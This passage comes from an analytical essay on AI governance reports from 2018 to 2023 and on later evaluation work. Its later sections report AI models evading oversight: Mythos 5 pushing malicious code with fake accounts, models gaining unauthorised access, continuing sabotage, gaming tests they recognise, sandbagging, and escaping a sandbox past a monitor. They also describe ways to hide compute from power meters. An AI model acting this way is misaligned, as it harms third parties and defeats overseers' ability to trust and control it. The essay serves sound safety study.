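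The report therefore seems to have been more a justification for withholding GPT-2 than the cause. It provided terms and options that OpenAI then applied to the model. Some people who worked on the report also helped make the decision, so it would be too generous to say they foresaw it. The report probably mattered less for GPT-3, because companies were already selling access to AI services in 2018 and OpenAI needed the revenue.

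### The forecasts after five years

The five-year period ended in February 2023. Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were illustrations and might not all come true, so it would be unfair to mark each one right or wrong. Their broader expectations are easier to assess.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was right that it would be difficult to stop AI systems from spreading. Others replicated GPT-2. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the model's weights, or parameters, later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

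The evidence on fake text is more mixed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that machines would write persuasive falsehoods, and GPT-2 could do so within two years. In a survey that the report cited, 62 percent of attendees at Black Hat, a security conference, expected attackers to use AI within 12 months, but OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2 in late 2019. People may still have tried to misuse it, since, as the report pointed out, it can be hard to tell whether an attack relied on AI, human labour or simple automation.

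*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave too little attention to general-purpose models. Most of its scenarios involve a system that does one job, such as choosing phishing victims or recognising a face. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict words, yet it could also translate, summarise and answer questions to some extent. Such a model is much harder to assess before publication because it has so many possible uses. Shevlane argued that staged release made this worse in one respect, because it drew attention to what was new about GPT-2. People discussed fake news and paid less attention to surveillance, for which earlier models were about as useful, even though automated surveillance was one of the report's main political concerns.

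Biological weapons are also missing from the scenarios. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses biotechnology mostly as a field whose publication rules AI researchers might learn from. OpenAI later considered the biological risk serious enough to test for it before releasing gpt-oss.

Other omissions were deliberate. The report excluded mass unemployment, wars that escalate because of fast autonomous weapons, and competition that leads developers to neglect safety, calling these threats real and urgent but beyond its scope. Competition later mattered even for GPT-2, since OpenAI's decision depended partly on what it expected Google to do. Some of the report's authors returned to this problem in their 2020 report.

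## What makes a safety claim verifiable, according to the 2020 report?

OpenAI publicly explained why it had withheld GPT-2, but outsiders had no good way to check the explanation. The same was true of much that AI developers told the public. By April 2020, when Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, more than 80 AI organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had announced ethical principles. These principles were not binding, and it was often unclear what they required in a particular case.

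Brundage and colleagues compared trust in AI developers with trust in air travel. Airline passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions rather than on a manufacturer's publicity about safety, although recent crashes had shown that these safeguards can fail. They wanted similar safeguards for AI. They still thought principles had some use, since a company that publishes them accepts them as a fair standard for judging its behaviour.

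In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, the announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, said that almost all developers wanted to act responsibly but that it had been unclear what they could do in practice. This diagnosis is generous, since a developer may know what to do and decide against it because of the cost. A longer list of options won't change that decision.

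### Evidence rather than proof

In the 2020 report, a verifiable claim must be precise enough to be wrong, but the evidence only has to show how likely it is to be true. One appendix lists kinds of claims that developers make, from "we will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" to a broad promise to act in line with society's interests. An inspector could find that a company had broken its data protocols, but it is hard to think of a finding that would settle whether the company had served society's interests. The authors acknowledged that developers' claims are often too vague to assess.

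This is much less than the mathematical proof that formal verification provides. Engineers use formal verification for some safety-critical software, but it works poorly for machine learning. Real models are usually too large for the available methods, which also require a mathematical statement of the property to be proved. Nobody knows how to write one for "safe" or "fair". Researchers have written them for narrower properties such as pointwise robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input will not fool the model. Proving this for one input gives little evidence about others.

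Brundage and colleagues could apply their concept of verifiability to many more claims because they settled for likelihood rather than proof. But people can disagree about whether the same evidence is enough, so they need a way to set out their reasoning.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In many industries, a company has to give its regulator an assurance case, a document that makes a structured argument for a claim such as "this nuclear power station is safe" and collects the evidence for it. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The 2020 report drew on a widely used version called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and defence.

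A claim in this scheme is a statement about a property of the system. Large claims rest on smaller ones, called subclaims. Evidence can come from tests, the design, the development process, past experience or formal proofs. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and engineers are supposed to write it out so that others can challenge it. They have to label any unsupported claim an assumption.

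The argument is often the weakest part. Suppose a company claims that it keeps users' data private, and its evidence is a proof that it uses differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results drawn from a dataset to limit how well anyone can tell whether a particular person was in it. Many users would take "private" to mean that nobody can learn anything about them from the data, which differential privacy does not guarantee. For example, a study showing that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who took no part. The company's claim could therefore mislead people even if its proof is correct.

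### The ten mechanisms

Brundage and colleagues proposed ten mechanisms for producing or checking such evidence. Four concern institutions, three concern software and three concern hardware.

| Mechanism | Who should act | Recommended step |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | A coalition of stakeholders | Create a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits |
| Red teaming | Organisations developing AI | Run exercises and share good practices and tools |
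| Bias and safety bounties | AI developers | Try paying outsiders who find flaws |
| Incident sharing | AI developers | Share more information about failures |
| Audit trails | Standards bodies, with academia and industry | Develop requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Interpretability | Organisations developing AI, funding bodies | Support research that helps with risk assessment and audits |
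| Privacy-preserving machine learning | AI developers | Develop, share and use tools, and measure them against common standards |
| Secure hardware | Industry and academia | Develop security features for AI chips, or agree on best practices |
| Precise compute measurement | One or more AI labs | Estimate the computing behind one project in great detail |
| Compute for academics | Government funding bodies | Substantially increase funding |

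Most of these steps are modest. The report recommends a task force to study audits, for instance, rather than audits themselves. None of its ten recommendations calls for a new law.

### Institutions

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, including trade secrets, personal data and details that would help people misuse a system, but secrecy can also protect them from scrutiny. A third-party auditor can examine confidential material and publish only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues thought the auditor could be a private organisation, a government agency or an independent body with government-backed powers to punish companies. They also discussed a "regulatory market", in which a government sets safety goals for an industry and private organisations compete to design the oversight that achieves them.

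The 2020 report conceded that nobody had established methods for auditing AI systems or worked out who should pay. An auditor may be lenient with a company that pays it. The report mentioned auditors' reputations as one safeguard, because companies prefer financial auditors whom others find credible. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues were less confident in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They noted that letting companies choose their auditors had repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment systems that don't make auditors depend on the companies they audit.

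Red teaming helps developers anticipate how their systems could go wrong or how people could misuse them, which they often fail to do alone. Few developers in 2020 had staff used to thinking like attackers. The report suggested a community of red-teaming professionals from several organisations, who could share the cost and notice attacks that work against many systems. But companies might not want to share proprietary information with such a group. If its members all used similar methods, they might also miss the same flaws and create a false sense of security.

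Bounties would give other outsiders a reason to look for flaws. Software companies already pay people who report security bugs, and the report recommended that AI developers try the same for bias and safety problems. Journalists and civil society groups had exposed several biased systems without being paid. The report warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to provide strong assurance, and some flaws are difficult to find even with a reward. A developer may also be unable to fix a biased model, though it can at least warn users.

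Companies mostly report successes, because publishing a failure embarrasses the company and benefits only others. To reduce the embarrassment, a neutral organisation could collect reports under a confidentiality agreement, remove the companies' names and put the reports in a shared database. The Partnership on AI had already begun a database of publicly known incidents. People using a shared database still couldn't tell whether a company had reported every incident.

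### Software

An audit trail is a log of the steps taken in designing, training and running an AI system. AI developers often had none comparable to the flight data recorder that investigators can consult after a plane crash. They could already record code changes, training runs and a model's outputs, but no standard specified which records to keep. Nuclear power and other industries have such a standard, IEC 61508. Whoever wrote one for AI would have to balance completeness against efficiency and decide how to prevent tampering. The report also called for any such standard to be free to read, which many technical standards are not.

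Interpretability research tries to explain how and why a model produces its outputs, which could help an auditor predict failures that ordinary tests miss. In 2020, researchers did not agree on what counted as an explanation, and they had trouble checking explanations because nobody had an independent account of what the model was doing. Brundage and colleagues warned that a clear but wrong explanation could lead people to trust a system they should not.

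Privacy-preserving machine learning covers ways to train or use a model without exposing personal data. In federated learning, the data stay on people's devices, which send out only model updates. Encrypted computation lets a model work on data that its operator cannot read.

A survey can illustrate how differential privacy works. Each person flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Nobody can be sure whether any one person's "yes" is true, but the researchers can still estimate the true share of people who would say yes. If that share is *p*, the expected share of yes answers is *p*/2 + 1/4. If 40 percent answer yes, the true share is about 30 percent.

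Each of these methods gives only partial protection. A model trained through federated learning can still memorise personal data, and differential privacy does not prevent theft of the model. The methods can also reduce accuracy, use more computing power and require skills that most developers lack. The report therefore calls for shared tools and common tests, but it notes that developers might optimise for a test rather than for real use.

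### Hardware

Some chips contain a secure enclave, an isolated area that keeps data safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine. An iPhone uses one to store data about its owner's face. A chip can also perform remote attestation, which means using a secret key to sign a statement of which software it is running. A customer could use this to check that a cloud company was running the model it had advertised rather than a cheaper one.

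In 2020, enclaves existed on general-purpose hardware, but the largest AI projects were moving to specialised chips. Adding security features to those chips would require new investment for every design and reduce performance somewhat. In one test cited in the report, training an image-recognition model in an enclave took 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 12.3 minutes outside it, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. Researchers had also already defeated some enclaves.

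Precise compute measurement was meant to make developers' figures comparable. Some developers published the computing power behind their models, but they counted it in different ways. For example, an operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, and a project that builds on an existing model may or may not count the work that went into that model. The report recommended a detailed trial at one or more labs rather than a universal requirement, because such accounting would be costly and its usefulness was uncertain.

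Figures that nobody can reproduce are hard to trust, which is one reason to give academics more computing power. They could then test large models, build open alternatives and check the companies' figures. The report acknowledges that this could use a lot of public money needed elsewhere, and that universities might come to depend on one supplier.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a US executive order for a time required developers to report to the government. The model has 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, and the developer trained it on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations by multiplying parameters by tokens by six. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training uses about four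 more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 36 percent of the limit. An auditor can then compare the operation count with the hardware. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16,000 chips do 6.4 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, the training run would take about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days.

The two calculations are useful together because they depend on different records. For the first, the auditor would need the model's configuration and the training logs, which show how many tokens it processed. For the second, the auditor would need records of which chips the developer assigned to the project and for how long. If these showed 16,000 chips at work for 130 days, the developer would need to explain the extra chip time. It might have come from a failed first attempt, or the run might have been larger than the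 developer claimed.

In the terms of Claims, Arguments and Evidence, the logs are the evidence and the arithmetic is the argument. The argument also depends on the assumption that the records cover everything the developer trained. They may be accurate about the declared run and omit another one. The same 16,000 chips would be free for the other 300 days of the year and could do 10²⁶ operations in 181 days. The developer could also rent chips elsewhere, and these would not appear in the project's records.

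To rule out a second run, the auditor would have to account for all of the developer's chips at all times. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an auditor might notice that a company had more computing power than it had reported using on a project. The discrepancy would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of a hidden run, because companies also use their chips for experiments and to serve customers.

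Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues later described four levels of audit, which differ in whether they could find such a run.

| Level | Evidence about computing | Could it find an undeclared run? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's statements about training | No | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates compute | No | $1 million or more |
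| 3 | Detailed logs and compute accounting, with cryptographic proof of their origin | Major runs, if the accounting is good enough | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Even fairly small runs | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 was at least very difficult at that time and level 4 infeasible. So the audits they considered practical would have to rely on the developer's word that there was no second run.

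An auditor who confirmed the developer's claim would still not know whether the model was safe. The 2020 report acknowledged in its conclusion that narrow claims are easier to verify, but that people usually care more about broad ones. It also acknowledged that nobody may bother to check a claim, and that the people an AI system harms may lack the power to do anything when a claim proves false. For these reasons, the report concluded that regulation would also be necessary, although none of its ten recommendations proposed any.

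### Races between developers

Brundage and colleagues also thought that verification could ease developers' fear that their rivals will skimp on safety. Two companies might each be willing to spend three months testing a new model if the other did the same, yet both skip the tests because neither can see whether the other is testing. Reliable evidence about each other's testing would remove the reason for that fear. Three of the report's authors, Amanda Askell, Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, had written about this problem in 2019.

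The argument depends on what the companies want. If a company wants to release first no matter what its rival does, evidence that the rival is careful won't help, and might even encourage the company to take advantage. Verification could then be useful only if customers or a government punished the company for skipping the tests. Some evidence could also make a race worse, because a company that learns how much computing power its rival is using may decide to buy more.

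### Arms control and antitrust law

States face a similar problem with weapons, and no higher authority can force them to keep an agreement. They mostly comply because they expect others to stop complying if they do not. The appendix on arms control identifies four conditions that make agreements more likely to succeed:

- there is a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons;
- the weapon seems more horrible than it is useful;
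- states can check that others are complying;
- the agreement needs only a few states to work.

AI does badly on several of these because it is widely available and its military and civilian uses overlap. The report therefore argues that a broad ban on military AI would probably fail, but that states might agree to prohibit particular uses.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* treats hardware as more promising. A chip can do only a limited number of operations a second, and inspectors can count and track chips, but people can easily copy code, data and trained models. The report presents hardware-based verification as an exploratory idea with major practical problems, but much of the later research on verification builds on it.

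Companies that cooperate also have to worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. American courts prohibit some agreements outright, such as direct limits on prices or output, and judge others by their effect on competition. They have consistently refused to accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that price competition between engineers was unsafe. The Supreme Court replied that Congress had already decided to protect competition.

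Two labs that agreed to delay their models for three months might therefore have trouble defending the agreement on safety grounds. Some cooperation, such as sharing know-how, is easier to justify because it can benefit consumers. The report recommended procedures that specify what competing labs may tell each other. An independent auditor could also reduce the legal risk, because each lab could show its confidential information to the auditor instead of its rival.

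### From analogy to AI safety cases

Since 2020, researchers have made considerable progress in adapting safety cases to frontier AI. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines an AI safety case as a structured, evidence-based rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a specific setting. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the UK's AI Safety Institute was working on outlines of such cases in early 2025 with GovAI, two frontier labs, and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The institute and GovAI had already published an outline about cyberattacks.

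The cyberattack case is an "inability" argument, which mainly claims that the model cannot give attackers dangerous help. The evidence comes mostly from tests of what the model can do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined how much confidence such an argument deserves by applying Assurance 2.0, an established engineering method, to this case. As models become more capable, fewer developers will be able to argue that theirs is too weak to be dangerous. The rest will have to show that their safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, which is harder to test.

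The templates were ahead of company practice. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* noted in January 2025 that no frontier company had yet published a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that engineers in older industries maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Doing the same would be hard for AI developers, who often change their models after release.

### Checking the declared training run

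Researchers have also developed better ways to check a training run that a developer has declared. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype of an audit trail. A developer submits a training job to a platform, which produces a signed list of the data, settings and resulting model. Anyone with the files can later check that nobody has changed them. The record covers only jobs that the developer submits.

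A more demanding approach is to repeat some of the training. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the verifier provides the model's starting state and receives a record of each update. The verifier then checks that each step begins where the previous one ended, and replays recorded steps to see whether they follow the declared program. The paper proves that an honest developer will always pass. Replaying steps is difficult in practice because fast training systems do not always produce exactly the same numbers twice. *OVIG* (2026) deals with this by comparing gradients, the values a training program uses to adjust the parameters, and allowing for small differences.

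Secure hardware has also progressed, and Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, supports secure enclaves, which most such chips lacked in 2020. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues reported that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system that uses these enclaves to let an evaluator and a developer work together without exposing their secrets. The test covered only small models that were not in commercial use. *OVIG* still describes hardware attestation as an incomplete safeguard, because attackers may find ways around a chip's protections.

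### Looking for the undeclared one

Detecting hidden runs remains the harder problem. One idea is to put a meter on a data centre's power supply, because every operation uses energy and the operator cannot alter what an outside meter records. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. But the energy an operation needs varies with the type of numbers and the data, so a cheating operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the rest for secret work. Kimpson and colleagues built runs that hid a substantial amount of computing this way while using the same total energy as an honest run.

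A meter on its own therefore gives only weak assurance. It is much more useful if the verifier can repeat the declared work, knows how fast the chips were running and can make some assumptions about the hidden work. When all these conditions were met, an operator could hide only work that used a small fraction of the machine's capacity. But no method for reliably observing the chips' speed is ready for use.

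A meter also helps only at sites that inspectors know about. Inspectors might find other sites if chips revealed their location. A chip would answer coded messages from trusted servers, and the delay would show the farthest away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that current chips lack this feature and that it could not be added to many of them later. A developer could also combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones to exceed a limit without the regulator's knowledge.

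Some other proposals exist only on paper. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to give cryptographic approval before a training run can start.

Two 2025 surveys, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, collected many such methods for use in treaties. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they dealt more with monitoring known facilities than with finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expected the search for hidden facilities to fail first as dangerous models require less computing power.

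Chip sales give some indication of who owns AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If the chips in the worked example were H100s, the developer could put 8,000 of them in a data centre that uses less than 10 megawatts and complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a year.

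## What did the 2023 paper on extreme risks ask model evaluations to do?

The records that auditors would inspect under the 2020 report's proposals reveal little about what a model can do. Even the developer may not know, because models pick up unintended abilities in training. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test models directly for extreme risks.

The paper defined "extreme" harm as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable political upheaval such as a war between states. Most evaluations at the time measured things like racial bias, truthfulness and the copying of copyrighted text. The paper left out harm from models that are bad at important jobs, which existing tests could already measure. It also left out risks that depend mainly on how society uses AI, because testing a model reveals little about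 them.

### Ability and inclination

The authors wanted dangerous capability evaluations because a person can misuse a model that has no harmful inclinations of its own. They also wanted alignment evaluations because a model might do harm that nobody asked for. The results are most useful together because, for example, a tendency to resist being shut down matters much more in a model that could copy itself to another computer.

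The paper names nine dangerous capabilities and says that the list is incomplete.

| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and avoid detection |
| Deception | Make people believe false statements, and keep track of what to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, or get them to act against their principles |
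| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of weapons, or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many steps, and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems, or speed up people who do |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, in a test or in real use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its developer's computers, earn money and run copies of itself |

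Developers cannot avoid all of these capabilities, since long-horizon planning also makes a model a better assistant. The paper therefore recommends that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. The model need not have every skill required, because a user could supply some of them or hire people who have them. A model that does well on alignment tests can still count as highly dangerous, but a developer needs those results, along with strong controls against misuse, before releasing it.

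Alignment evaluations look for behaviour such as seeking power, pursuing goals nobody gave the model, or colluding with other AI systems against people. They also check whether the model resists users who want help doing harm. The paper predicted that these tests would be the hardest to build, because a model has to behave well in every setting and testers can try only some of them. A chatbot's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. The paper suggested using AI to write large numbers of tests, setting traps that tempt a model to misbehave, and studying its internal workings.

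The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since run evaluations of this kind. AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and found none that did so unprompted. When Anthropic's models were placed in tests with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did.

### From a test result to a decision

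"Model evaluation for extreme risks" called for evaluation results to inform decisions about training, release, security and disclosure. For example, the results could inform a developer's decision about whether to train a model that it worries will be good at cyberattacks.

Before training, the developer would test its earlier models and some small experimental ones. The tasks should range from easy to very hard, perhaps from spotting a known flaw in a program to breaking into a well-defended network unnoticed. The developer would use the scores to forecast the new model's performance, then repeat the tests on that model at intervals during training. If the model was much better at hacking than expected, the developer could pause to find out why, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to make firm promises to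 customers or investors about release dates, because such promises make it harder to stop.

Three groups would test the finished model. The developer's staff would run tests that, according to the paper, nothing can replace. Outside researchers, probably working through an API, could explore questions the staff had missed. An independent auditor would judge, or help judge, whether release was safe. All of them would need to try hard to bring out the model's abilities, for instance by giving it hacking tools or training it further, since an attacker might do the same. They should also test it before its safety training, which can hide what it is able to do.

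If evaluators found that the model could help a small group shut down a country's power grid, it would count as highly dangerous under the paper's rule. The developer could withhold the model, or it could offer it to a few customers, block further training by users, filter its answers and limit how many steps it takes without supervision. The developer's own programmers might also have to wait to use it, because a model that is good at cyberattacks could insert hidden flaws into the code it writes for them.

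Security matters because anyone who stole the model could use it without these restrictions. The paper recommends isolating risky models from the systems around them, requiring two people to authorise any change, and preparing to cut a model off quickly. It also treats the model itself as a possible attacker, alongside outsiders and staff.

The developer would then have to decide whom to tell. Regulators and other labs could benefit from a warning, but a detailed report might show rivals how far ahead the developer was and tempt them to rush. As one compromise, the paper suggests that labs tell each other promptly about alignment problems, but report a dangerous capability only when it passes a high threshold, and withhold the details until release. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model, test it again before giving it new tools, and withdraw it if necessary.

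Shevlane and colleagues did not say which score should stop a release. Labs later tried to set such thresholds in their safety frameworks. The paper asked policymakers to consider requiring outside audits of highly capable models and making clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. This went further than the 2020 recommendations, even though most of its authors worked for companies that such a requirement would cover.

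The paper also said that few outside auditors existed. There are more now, but their access is often narrower than the paper described. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, it worked only from the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

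### Limits and hazards the authors saw

The paper lists several reasons why dangerous models could pass evaluations. Some risks depend on the world outside the model, including tools that do not exist yet. Testers may fail to imagine how a disaster could happen. They may also miss abilities that a model already has. For example, GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. Other abilities appear only in large models, so tests on small ones do not reveal them. People may also trust the results too much. Shevlane (2023) wrote in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a summary for Google DeepMind, that model evaluation "is not a panacea".

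Testing can also do damage. Test questions about cyberattacks, and the methods testers use to bring out a model's abilities, could help somebody train a model to carry out attacks. If developers train on the tests, by accident or on purpose, models may learn to pass them without becoming safer. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. It suggests that auditors keep some tests private.

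*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) also warned that testing could harm bystanders. It gave a mild example from tests of GPT-4, in which the model wrote deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. More serious cases occurred in 2026. AISI gave Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a hacking exercise with internet access and its cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

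The testers had removed protections to measure the model's full ability, much as the 2023 paper advised, but had not added enough others. Scientific American noted that AISI had no purpose-built system for monitoring the tests live. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it added live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access before resuming most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In the tests, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

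### Models that recognise a test

Shevlane and colleagues warned that a model might notice it was being evaluated and behave well only during the evaluation. In 2023 that was largely a prediction. Researchers now call the ability to notice an evaluation "evaluation awareness", and it is common. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models.

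The best evidence that this awareness can change behaviour comes from experiments that alter a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied covert misbehaviour in a model called o3. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. So o3 behaved better when it thought it was being tested, though it still misbehaved fairly often.

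Findings on other models are less simple. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose for the evaluation made them worse. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning.

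*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of "agent behaviour". The cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed. The author called the work very tentative, but it fits with what Hsu and Arnesen found, because the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

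Testers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which works less well if the model doesn't write down its suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent in which the model mentioned it.

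Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

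### What a pass is worth

Evaluation awareness weakens a good result much more than a bad one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model would behave dangerously in real use. Its tests catch 90 percent of dangerous models and never fail a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 2 percent:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

Now suppose that a dangerous model would recognise the tests 70 percent of the time and then behave well. The tests would catch only 27 percent of dangerous models (0.9 × 0.3), and a pass would leave the chance of danger at about 15 percent:

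(0.2 × 0.73) / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8) ≈ 0.154

I made these numbers up, and real developers do not know theirs, which is much of the problem. Anthropic's investigators found that test awareness shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of the audit transcripts they examined, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company said little about whether this made the model look safer, or by how much. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise. Better training could explain it, or the models could have realised that it was a test.

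Capability tests have a related weakness, since a model could deliberately do badly on them. A safety case that relies on the model being unable to help attackers would then be based on a score that is too low. Cheating can also raise scores. AISI described a model that, when given an impossible, misconfigured task, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testers' systems.

Bad behaviour in a test is still worth taking seriously, even if the model justifies it by saying that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

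Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's full reasoning and internal activity, and to the tools that some labs use to suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic has used such tools on two models and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo would benefit from this access as an evaluator, but its argument is sound, because a tester who sees only a model's answers has little chance of detecting that the model suspects a test unless it says so. Developers are also relying less on tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke failures.

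### Reception

People who worried about catastrophic risk warmly welcomed the paper. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *DeepMind*, a post on the EA Forum, called it "the first great public writeup" on using evaluations to avert existential catastrophe. Stein-Perlman hoped it would help establish that responsible labs should run such evaluations and that governments should require them. Stein-Perlman also pointed out that some authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came from outside Google DeepMind.

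In January 2025, Broderick McDonald commented under the post that the evaluations were useful but that near-term risks from malicious actors needed more focus. This criticism is only partly fair, because misuse is central to the paper and cyber-offence comes first in its list of capabilities. But the paper's threshold for extreme harm excludes most of what criminals do with AI, such as fraud and blackmail, so a model could pass every test in the scheme and still be very useful to criminals. AI ethics researchers have objected more broadly to the emphasis on catastrophe.

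Another reader thought the paper had mostly aged well but disagreed with it about alignment evaluations. The reader argued that these could not provide much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, so once a model has dangerous capabilities, developers should assume it is misaligned and use controls that would contain it anyway. This avoids relying on a test that the model may recognise, but the controls have to work. 凤凰网科技 reported that Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's weakest simulated sandbox in 45 percent of its attempts without alerting a monitor that could see only its actions. The figure for earlier models was below 15 percent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

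## What did the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation propose, and who objected?

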